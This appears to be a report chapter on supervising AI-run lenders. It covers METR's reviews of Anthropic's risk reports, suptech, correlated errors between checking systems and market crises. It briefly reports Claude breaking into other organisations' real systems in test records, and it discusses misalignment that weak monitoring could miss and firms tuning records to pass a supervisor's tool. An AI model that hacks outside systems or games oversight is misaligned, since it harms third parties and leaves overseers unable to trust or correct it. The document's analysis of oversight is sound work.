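A clean audit opinion covers less than a supervisor may think. If the lender earns $100 million a year before tax, an auditor using the common rule of thumb of 5 per cent of pre-tax profit would treat errors below about $5 million as immaterial. A faulty payment agent that sent $100,000 a day to the wrong people would take 50 days to reach that figure. Wrongful loan refusals might never reach it, because a refused loan leaves no balance to misstate.

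### Auditors who use AI themselves

An AI tool can read every loan instead of a sample. The lender makes about 1.25 million loans in 250 working days. If the tool flagged 1 per cent of them, the audit team would need about 4,167 hours to review the 12,500 flagged loans at 20 minutes each. A team without that much time might make the tool less sensitive, and the claim to have checked every loan would then mean little.

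The auditor's tool might also share a weakness with the agent it checks. Suppose the lender's agent accepts 100 forged payslips in a year and the auditor's tool normally catches 90 per cent of forgeries. About ten forgeries will get past both systems if they fail for unrelated reasons, but nearly all 100 might get through if both run on the same supplier's model and miss the same signs.

Audit firms can test how well their tools work, but the largest UK firms had done little of this by mid-2025. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of automated tools, including AI, at the six largest firms. It found little formal monitoring of how the tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly tracked how much their teams used the tools, often to manage software licences, which doesn't show whether a tool misses more errors than the method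 it replaced.

A firm could measure the effect by planting 200 known errors in old audit files and giving the files to teams with and without the tool. If the teams with the tool found 170 and the others 140, the firm would have some evidence that the tool helped. It would also want to know how serious the extra 30 errors were and how many false alarms the teams had to investigate. The FRC's finding means that a supervisor cannot take a firm's word that AI has improved its audits, though it does not show that AI has made them worse.

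Alongside the review, the FRC published guidance with a worked example of an AI tool and advice on what auditors should document. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, had already changed its standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis. Those changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. In August 2025 it postponed by a year, to December 2026, a broader standard on firms' quality control that also covers their technology. Neither the 2024 changes nor the quality control standard requires a test like the one with planted errors.

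### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders have also begun to inspect the companies that build AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks of its systems. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has reviewed several of these reports, though it holds no government licence for this work.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of a small sample of staff, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests.

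The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

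METR had much better access for its November work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls that access "employee-like". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. That is roughly 1,100 hours, little more than the time needed to review 2,995 loan decisions. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

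In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Access affected what METR could say. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The difference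 mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy set a threshold at a doubling of the pace of research, if plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Inspection can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering records for METR in August, the company came across a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

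### What a regulator could learn from the published version

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

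The main published evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A regulator could infer that progress had probably sped up, but could not establish from the scores alone that it had doubled. To accept METR's figure, the regulator would have to trust METR's reading of evidence that outsiders could not check.

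Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version. In the week that METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The published version would be most useful to a regulator as a guide to what to ask for. Its list of redactions shows what kinds of evidence exist, and a regulator with legal powers could demand that evidence in confidence. The regulator could also ask how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

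Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR should not count as a check because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it shares a building with some of them, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can end its access at will. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

METR's conduct addresses part of this concern. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But METR still lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot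 throw out for writing a critical report. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", which would give private inspectors a legal basis. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several competing private regulators. Each regulator would work out the technical requirements for reaching those outcomes and check that its clients met them. An AI company would have to sign up with one of these regulators, and the government would consider it in good standing as long as its regulator did. A regulator could lose its licence if its methods failed to achieve the outcomes.

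Hadfield compares this with FINRA, a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. FINRA has no competitors, so closing it would leave a large gap. If there were several private regulators, the government could close one and its clients could move to another. Competition should also attract investment in better ways to test AI, which governments have struggled to develop.

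Private regulators could be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. Hadfield argues that this is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and may well be less likely. Public regulators can also be captured, through campaign finance, jobs in industry and a lack of expertise. A private regulator would have more money for experts, and it would lose all its business if it lost its licence.

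Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would compete to be less burdensome, and sees this as a benefit as long as they still achieve the required outcomes. This competition works where the government can measure outcomes quickly, as with differences in loan approvals between men and women, which can show up within days.

Regulators are much harder to judge by their records when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose each client of a careful regulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic failure in a year, and each client of a lenient one has a 1 in 100 chance. If each regulator has five clients, the chance of five years without any failure is about 98 per cent for the careful one and 78 per cent for the lenient one. About three times in four, neither regulator would have a failure on its record,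 and companies would have good reason to prefer the lenient one.

The government might also lose the ability to judge its private regulators once they employed all the experts. Hadfield answers that judging results takes less technical skill than designing the methods. There would be fewer private regulators than AI companies, the government could demand data from them as a condition of the licence, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other's false claims. She concedes that the scheme depends entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the private regulators well. Regulatory markets could therefore help a capable state oversee more, but they would not make up for a state's lack of its own experts.

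The government could keep some of that expertise by repeating part of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If the supervisor of 50 lenders delegated its reviews and repeated one decision in 20, it would need about 2,500 hours a year, less than two examiners' time. For rare disasters, the government would have to test the private regulators' methods directly rather than wait for the outcomes.

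### Deciding whether to rely on an audit report

A supervisor who receives a report on an AI-run operation could go through these steps before relying on it.

1. Write down the claim that the supervisor needs to rely on, and check that the auditor examined that claim for the right agent, version and dates. An opinion on the lender's accounts says nothing about whether it refused the right applicants.
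2. Find out who chose the auditor, who pays, and who can end the work. If the answer is the firm each time, a favourable finding needs more support from other evidence than an unfavourable one.
3. Ask which records and systems the auditor requested and did not get. If the missing evidence bears directly on the claim, obtain it or don't rely on that part of the report.
4. Ask what the firm could change or remove before publication, and get the full version. If the law doesn't allow this, ask the auditor which conclusions depend on the missing material.
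5. Ask how often the auditor's method catches known errors. An auditor who has never measured this can describe the work but cannot say how much comfort a clean result should give.
6. Choose 20 of the auditor's cases at random and repeat the checks. If the auditor misjudged one case in ten, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one mistake will be among them.

An outside evaluator's report may be adequate for one purpose but not for another. METR's November assessment gives a regulator good grounds to demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but its published figures are too uncertain to support a legal penalty that applies only if progress has doubled.

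## Using AI and other technology to supervise

A supervisor that is short of examiners can also use software to do part of their work. Supervisory technology, or suptech, is the use of data tools and AI by authorities in their own oversight. The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the word "suptech" in 2017, when it set out to use new technology to supervise more effectively and reduce firms' compliance burden.

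In the 1990s, supervisors in richer countries were already calculating ratios from banks' accounts to check on the banks between inspections. Today's tools handle far more data, and some can analyze text. The Federal Reserve runs statistical tests on hundreds of variables from banks' financial statements to find the banks where risks are most likely to emerge. The Bank of Spain searches credit files for loans that banks may have wrongly classified as sound. Australia's securities regulator uses AI to find misleading investment promotions online, according to CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*.

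### From a bank's return to an examiner's decision

Brazil's central bank has used a suptech tool since the end of 2010 to watch institutions that it inspects on site only every one to three years. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, describe how it works:

1. Banks and other lenders file their balance sheets every month or quarter.
2. The software checks the figures against validation rules and tests whether they are consistent with each other.
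3. It compares each institution with its own past and with similar institutions, and looks for contradictions in its reports. For example, the deposits at a bank's branches should add up to the total that the parent bank reports.
4. If something looks wrong, the software sends an automatic alert to a monitoring unit.
5. An analyst there looks into the alert, writes up the concern and notifies the department that supervises the institution.
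6. That department asks the institution for more information and decides what to do, which can be anything from an email to a visit.

The tool can raise an alert even when a bank is above the legal minimum for capital. If that minimum were 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets, for example, a fall from 16 to 12 per cent in a few months could still trigger an alert. The tool is an early-warning system rather than an AI agent, and people make every decision after the alert.

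Between 2010 and 2022 this process led to action at 204 of the 1,285 institutions that lent to companies. Half of the concerns took 25 days or less to resolve. Degryse and colleagues compared these institutions' accounts before and after the action with those of institutions that faced none. Reported problem loans and provisions for losses rose by about 20 per cent. The banks were probably reporting more honestly, since they also lowered their credit ratings of their riskiest borrowers, bringing them closer to other banks' ratings of the same firms. The institutions also cut lending to borrowers in arrears by 5 per cent relative to more creditworthy ones.

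The central bank had imposed no penalties and announced nothing publicly. Degryse and colleagues conclude that institutions became more careful because they learned what the supervisor thought and how much it could find out. The effects were larger when experienced supervisors handled the case. Other banks in the same municipality also changed their reporting.

The institutions the tool picked were larger and had thinner capital buffers than the rest, but the results held when the researchers matched them with similar institutions. This is good evidence that the warnings and follow-up together changed how banks behaved, but weaker evidence that the software itself did, because an examiner who spotted the same problem by hand and sent the same email might have had the same effect.

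### How many authorities use suptech

The number of financial authorities with a live suptech tool rose from 54 in 2022 to 171 in 2024 and 197 in 2025, according to Wellington and Resch's *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* and earlier editions of the survey they cite. Some of the growth may come from better counting. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 16* reports that 139 authorities took part in the 2024 survey, so the count of 171 users must rely partly on information from other years.

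CGAP, which works on access to finance in poorer countries, reports that 85 per cent of authorities in advanced economies use suptech, compared with 53 per cent in emerging and developing economies. These figures probably cover suptech of all kinds, since only 30 per cent of the authorities in emerging and developing economies were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis. CGAP sometimes describes them, however, as figures for AI-powered suptech. It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing. Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025) reported that it had fallen from 25 per cent in 2023 to 14 per cent in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with CGAP's gap of 32 percentage points a year later. The surveys may have reached different authorities.

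An authority counts as a user of supervisory technology (suptech) if it has a single tool, even one that only checks whether banks have filled in their forms. *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, a 2025 Central Banking benchmark, found that 21 of 33 institutions used suptech, and 20 of those 21 used it to collect or validate data. This is useful because risk signals depend on accurate data, but it doesn't replace an examiner.

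### What distinguishes authorities with many tools

*Making suptech work*, a BIS study by Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025), uses the 2024 survey to identify which authorities had adopted the most tools. For each of 104 possible uses of suptech, the 112 authorities in the sample reported whether they had an early trial, a working prototype or a fully deployed tool. They had deployed 6.9 tools on average, but many had deployed none and one had deployed 45.

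With so many zeros, the researchers used a two-stage "hurdle" model. The first stage estimates the chance that an authority has any tools at all, and the second estimates how many it has if it has at least one. If $\pi$ is the chance of having none and $f(y)$ is the chance of having $y$ tools under an ordinary model for counts, then for any $y$ above zero

$$P(Y=y)=(1-\pi)\,\frac{f(y)}{1-f(0)}.$$

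Dividing by $1-f(0)$ takes zero out of the ordinary model, because the first stage already covers it. Suppose 60 per cent of authorities have some tools, and these have ten each on average, so the overall average is six. It could rise to eight because more authorities got started (80 per cent instead of 60) or because those that had already started built more (about 13 each instead of ten). Each might need a different policy, so it helps to separate them.

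Authorities that only supervise banks were more likely than central banks to have deployed at least one supervisory technology (suptech) tool, perhaps because supervision there doesn't have to compete with other functions for money. Among authorities that had started deploying tools, those with a dedicated suptech unit had deployed about 6.5 more on average than those without one.

Gambacorta and colleagues also looked at written strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech. Authorities with all three had about 20 more tools on average, according to the paper's summary. Those with only one tended to have fewer deployed tools than those with none. The researchers suggest that a single plan is not enough and that suptech strategies often focus on experiments rather than on putting tools to use.

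The figure of 20 is weakly supported. Only 26 per cent of the sample had a suptech strategy, so at most 29 authorities had all three. The regression behind it gives 24.3 for the combination of all three, but this is an interaction term, which normally has to be added to the terms for single strategies and pairs. Adding all seven terms gives about 47, more than any authority in the sample had deployed. The terms in this kind of model don't add up exactly, but the mismatch is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

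The study also doesn't establish that strategies or units cause adoption. A generous budget and an enthusiastic chief executive might lead an authority to write strategies, set up a unit and buy tools. Another authority might set up a unit because it already had many tools and needed someone to maintain them. The data come from one year of one survey, so they can't show which came first. Following the same authorities for several years before and after they set up a unit would be more informative.

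Even if a unit leads to more tools, those tools may not improve supervision. An authority with 20 unused dashboards would still score very well in this study.

### Generative AI and the first supervisory agents

Supervisors have used generative AI mainly for office tasks. In *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) surveyed 42 authorities for the BIS in early 2025 and found that 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision. Only 12 were using it, mostly to draft, summarise and translate documents, often with public products such as ChatGPT. Use was optional for supervisors at most of these 12, and only one authority had a generative AI tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

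The tools in development were more ambitious. One authority was building a system to read the minutes of bank board meetings and report how far each director dominated the discussion. Another had developed a tool that grades how well payment firms comply by reading their auditors' lengthy compliance reports, which come in formats ranging from scanned pages to slides. Supervisors use the grades to choose which firms to examine next. Authorities said the main difficulties in adopting such tools for supervision were inaccurate output and getting staff to accept them.

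A later survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which covered all kinds of AI, had similar results. Of 130 authorities, 48 per cent were exploring AI or hardly using it, 33 per cent were running pilots, and about 20 per cent had gone further. In advanced economies 31 per cent were scaling up their use, compared with 9 per cent elsewhere. The most common supervisory use was detecting market misconduct. Of the authorities with that task, 31 per cent had at least piloted AI for it, but only 9 per cent had fully deployed it. Nearly half of the authorities said they lacked training, skilled staff, good data or suitable technology. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* reports that 30 per cent of financial institutions had deployed generative AI broadly, compared with 2 per cent of supervisory authorities.

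Britain's FCA has gone furthest in announcing plans to use AI agents itself. In its 2026/27 work programme, it said it was building an AI tool in-house to speed up decisions on which firms to authorise, with staff "at the heart of decision-making". In June its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. In July the Mills Review recommended that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", as Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) reports. By October the FCA planned to become an "agentic regulator" that would automate more of its supervisory work and intervene faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

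Workload is one reason supervisors use AI. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), the FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is due to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, such as law and accountancy practices. About two dozen professional bodies now share that work. The FCA could hardly hire enough people to read every filing, so it needs a way to decide which to read first.

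In a speech drafted for 22 October, Rathi suggested that agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists kept the difficult judgements, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*. These plans are mostly statements of intent, without error rates or results.

### Can AI supervisors match AI-run firms?

Part of the case for supervisory agents is that they could make it affordable to review every decision. Doing this at 50 lenders like the hypothetical one would take about 20,800 people working full-time. If an AI tool could review a decision for ten cents, reviewing the same 500,000 daily decisions would cost $50,000 a day, or $12.5 million in a year of 250 working days. That is a lot of money for a supervisor, but the state could cover it by charging each lender $250,000.

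A supervisor can also see patterns that no single lender can. Suppose a gang submits forged payslips made from the same template, two to each of 12 lenders. Each lender has only two odd documents among thousands, but a tool that reads all the lenders' files can compare 24 with identical spacing and the same employer. To notice this, the supervisor needs the files from all 12 lenders in a usable form and the legal right to combine them, but it doesn't need the most advanced model.

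But supervisory agents don't remove the obstacles to getting records. If the lender never stored the credit report its agent used, an AI examiner will be no better at finding the error than a human. Collecting detailed records from 50 lenders also creates an attractive target for hackers. Structured Retail Products' *Iosco highlights expanding role of supervisory technology*, which covers a survey by the international body of securities regulators, lists cyber risk, funding gaps and skills shortages among the authorities' continuing concerns.

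Firms can also adapt to the supervisor's tool. A lender that can guess how the tool works, perhaps because both bought theirs from the same supplier, can adjust its records until they pass. It can test thousands of variations on its own copy, while the supervisor may update its tool only once a year. Keeping some checks secret and changing them often would make this harder.

Supervisors can probably use AI to read as much as AI-run firms produce, if they get the records and the money. It is much less certain that they would catch what the firms miss.

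### When both systems miss the same breach

Suppose the hypothetical lender has an AI system that checks its credit agents' decisions for breaches of the rules, and the supervisor has a tool that checks them again. Each misses 10 per cent of breaches. If their errors are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 per cent. But two systems built on similar models may miss the same breaches, as with the auditor's tool and the forged payslips. If each misses a share $m$ of breaches and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

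$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

A correlation of 0 means a miss by one system makes a miss by the other no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same breaches. If each system misses 10 per cent of breaches and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5 per cent.

The table gives the results for 1,000 breaches, of which the lender's own system misses 100.

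| Correlation of errors | Breaches that both systems miss | Share of the lender's misses that the supervisor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The right-hand column matters most to a supervisor, because the lender should already have dealt with the breaches its own system caught. With a correlation of 0.5, a tool that catches 90 per cent of all breaches in a trial catches fewer than half of those that get past the lender, so an authority that judged the tool by its trial score alone would badly overrate it.

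Firms and supervisors often use the same suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, OpenAI was the most common source of general-purpose AI models for both, used by 76 per cent of firms and 48 per cent of authorities. If they chose independently, a randomly selected firm and authority would both use OpenAI about 36 per cent of the time. This overlap doesn't show how closely their errors are correlated. An organisation may use several suppliers' models, and two systems built on the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions and data. Models from different suppliers can also share a weakness.

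The supervisor could measure the correlation by planting 1,000 known breaches in test files and running both systems on them. If each system missed 100 and their errors were independent, both would miss about ten of the same breaches. If both missed 55 of the same breaches, the correlation would be 0.5. The supervisor could then switch to a different model, or add a fixed rule for the type of breach that both systems miss.

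Two systems can also make the same mistake because they read the same wrong document. A supervisory tool that relied on the credit report with the paid-off car loan would uphold the refusal of 3 March, no matter which company built it. Only information from elsewhere, such as the applicant's own bank statements or the car lender's records, would reveal the error. A supervisor with a limited budget might therefore gain more from a second source of data than from a second model.

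### False alarms and examiners who defer to the tool

A tool that catches most breaches can still create too much work for examiners. Suppose 10 of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions break a rule. The tool catches nine of them, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 sound decisions, which is about 100. Examiners have to review 109 alerts a day, and only about 8 per cent are real breaches. At 20 minutes per alert, this takes 36 hours, a full day's work for between four and five people. For 50 such lenders, the supervisor would need about 227 examiners just to review alerts.

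It could make the tool less sensitive. If the tool then caught seven breaches a day at each lender and flagged 0.1 per cent of sound decisions, examiners would have 17 alerts a day at each lender, and about 41 per cent of them would be real. The tool would also miss two more breaches a day. That may be acceptable for minor mistakes in letters, but not for payments to criminals, so one setting is unlikely to suit every rule.

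The Brazilian tool avoids much of this problem by looking for troubled institutions instead of faulty decisions. The 204 institutions in the study faced at least 239 actions over about 12 years, or roughly 20 a year, which is few enough for a supervisory department to follow up properly. But such a tool could easily miss a lender with a healthy balance sheet whose agents wrongly refuse ten applicants a day.

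Examiners can also trust a tool too much. CGAP lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough thought, among the main risks of AI in supervision. An examiner with a stack of alerts has little reason to open a file that the tool has cleared, so nobody may discover what it misses. Many false alarms can instead lead examiners to trust the tool too little. If 11 of the morning's 12 alerts were false, an examiner may dismiss the next one without reading it.

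Leaving the tool optional, as most authorities in Prenio's survey did, limits both the damage from examiners deferring to it and the benefit of using it. The danger grows once the tool's output determines which files anyone opens. The supervisor could then have examiners review a random sample of the files the tool cleared, and record their own assessment of a file before they see the tool's.

The supervisor could also test directly for deference. It could give one group of examiners 100 old cases with the tool's verdicts attached, with 20 of the verdicts deliberately made wrong, and give a similar group the same cases without verdicts. If the first group judges only 8 of those 20 cases correctly and the second judges 15 correctly, the tool's wrong verdicts are misleading examiners. The supervisor should also compare the groups on the other 80 cases, because the tool's correct verdicts may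 help enough to make up for the harm from the wrong ones.

### Whether suptech improves supervision

Authorities that use suptech mostly say it works. In a 2025 survey that CGAP cites, 71 per cent of authorities in emerging and developing economies said suptech had automated and streamlined their work, 64 per cent that it had made their data more accurate and reliable, and 62 per cent that it had helped them detect and reduce risks. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 14* describes similar reports from European supervisors of money-laundering controls, who had put nearly half of their suptech tools into use. But officials are not neutral judges of tools they chose and paid for, and few seem to have measured the results. In the Cambridge Centre's survey, 63 per cent of authorities found it difficult to measure the value of their AI.

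The Brazilian study is much stronger evidence, because it rests on banks' accounts and loan records instead of officials' opinions. In May 2025 Degryse and colleagues called it the first empirical analysis of how suptech influences bank behaviour, and described the effectiveness of these tools as "largely unexamined". The study supports the claim that supervisors who act on a tool's warnings can make banks report more honestly and lend more cautiously. It compares banks before and after a warning, so it does not establish that the tool detects more problems than examiners would, or that fewer banks fail.

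An authority could run an experiment to test whether examiners find more breaches when a tool chooses which files they examine. It might take 200 similar lenders, let the tool choose the files at a random half, let examiners choose at the other half, and allow the same number of hours for each. If examiners found 60 serious breaches at the lenders where the tool chose and 35 at the others, the authority would have good grounds for using the tool more widely. It would also need a random sample of files from every lender to learn what both methods missed.

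Bank failures are too rare for a test of this kind. Suppose one bank in 200 fails each year and suptech halves that rate. Researchers would need about 9,400 years of bank records with the tool, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 500 banks in each group, that would take about 19 years, and no authority would still be using the same tool by then.

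## Keeping pace with fast and complex markets

A supervisory tool that spots a problem on the day it begins helps little if the authority takes a year to respond. Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a sector and an effective response by the responsible authority. It includes the time the authority takes to notice the change, understand it, decide what to do and act.

Suppose a faulty update makes the hypothetical lender's agents approve 200 loans a day that they should refuse. The supervisor notices after 30 days, when a monthly return arrives. It then needs 20 days to find the cause, 30 to decide on an order and 10 to make the lender comply. In those 90 days the lender makes 18,000 bad loans, worth $72 million. A daily data feed would cut the first delay to one day and prevent 5,800 of those loans, but the other 60 days of delay would remain.

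### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

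FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:28, the E-Mini fell 5 per cent and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell 6 per cent. In the last 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded some 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

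Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' computers had cut back their trading when prices moved past preset limits, so the only bids left for some orders to sell at any price were "stub quotes", placeholders that nobody expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny. About 14 per cent of securities fell 10 per cent or more below their 2:40 p.m. price, but most had recovered by 3 p.m.

Everybody noticed the crash of 6 May 2010 at once, but regulators took months to reconstruct it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings after twelve days, with six working hypotheses and no settled cause. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final report to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The reconstruction took about 7,000 times as long as the half-hour event, and it was still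 incomplete. In April 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though researchers dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

The main reason for the delay was poor data. In their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CFTC and SEC staff noted that trades took microseconds while data collection was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Exchanges kept separate records in different formats. Some sources covered only completed trades and left out the time, and others did not identify the customer. Investigators could not follow an order that a broker had split among several markets. Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* describes dozens of regulators spending four months on records that did not match and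 were sometimes wrong.

On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC still lacked a full explanation but approved a rule that stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. An authority can make a rule like this without knowing why prices move.

### Fourteen years to build an audit trail

On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail to supply the missing data. It would record every order in US shares and options across all markets, from the customer's instruction to execution or cancellation, including any changes along the way. The SEC first wanted the data in real time and estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to build. Many firms objected to the cost and to real-time reporting. The SEC's final rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading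 day to report and left the exchanges and FINRA to design the system.

The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and they declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the cost of building it at more than $500 million.

Running costs also exceeded expectations. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency estimated in 2016 that the system would cost $55.8 million a year. The original budget for 2025 was $248 million, and after savings the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Costs exceeded the estimate partly because trading grew. The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024.

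A federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangements in 2025, and other plaintiffs dispute the SEC's power to require the system at all. To protect privacy, the SEC has also let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators who want the name behind an order still have to use an older system.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and to fund it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that comments are due by 25 January 2027. The SEC's chair had said in August that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to Markets Media.

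The proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for programs that react in one millisecond to respond to each other 100 times, so investigators could not always tell from the timestamps which firm had acted first. With the audit trail, another reconstruction should still take much less than 147 days. But the data may not arrive until the next morning, too late for anyone to use it to intervene in a half-hour crash.

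### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, involved a different kind of delay, because its supervisors had much of the information they needed. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits exceeded the limit for federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

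According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. They had issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals in November 2021. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating to "fair" and began drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems, but they still had not finished it more than seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

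On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its customers withdrew about $16.7 billion over ten days.

| Delay | Flash crash | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
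| Noticing | Minutes | Examiners recorded interest-rate weaknesses from 2020 |
| Understanding | 147 days to the final report | Examiners still underestimated the danger in 2023 |
| Deciding | 35 days for pauses in single shares; 26 months for the audit trail rule | More than seven months on an unfinished agreement |
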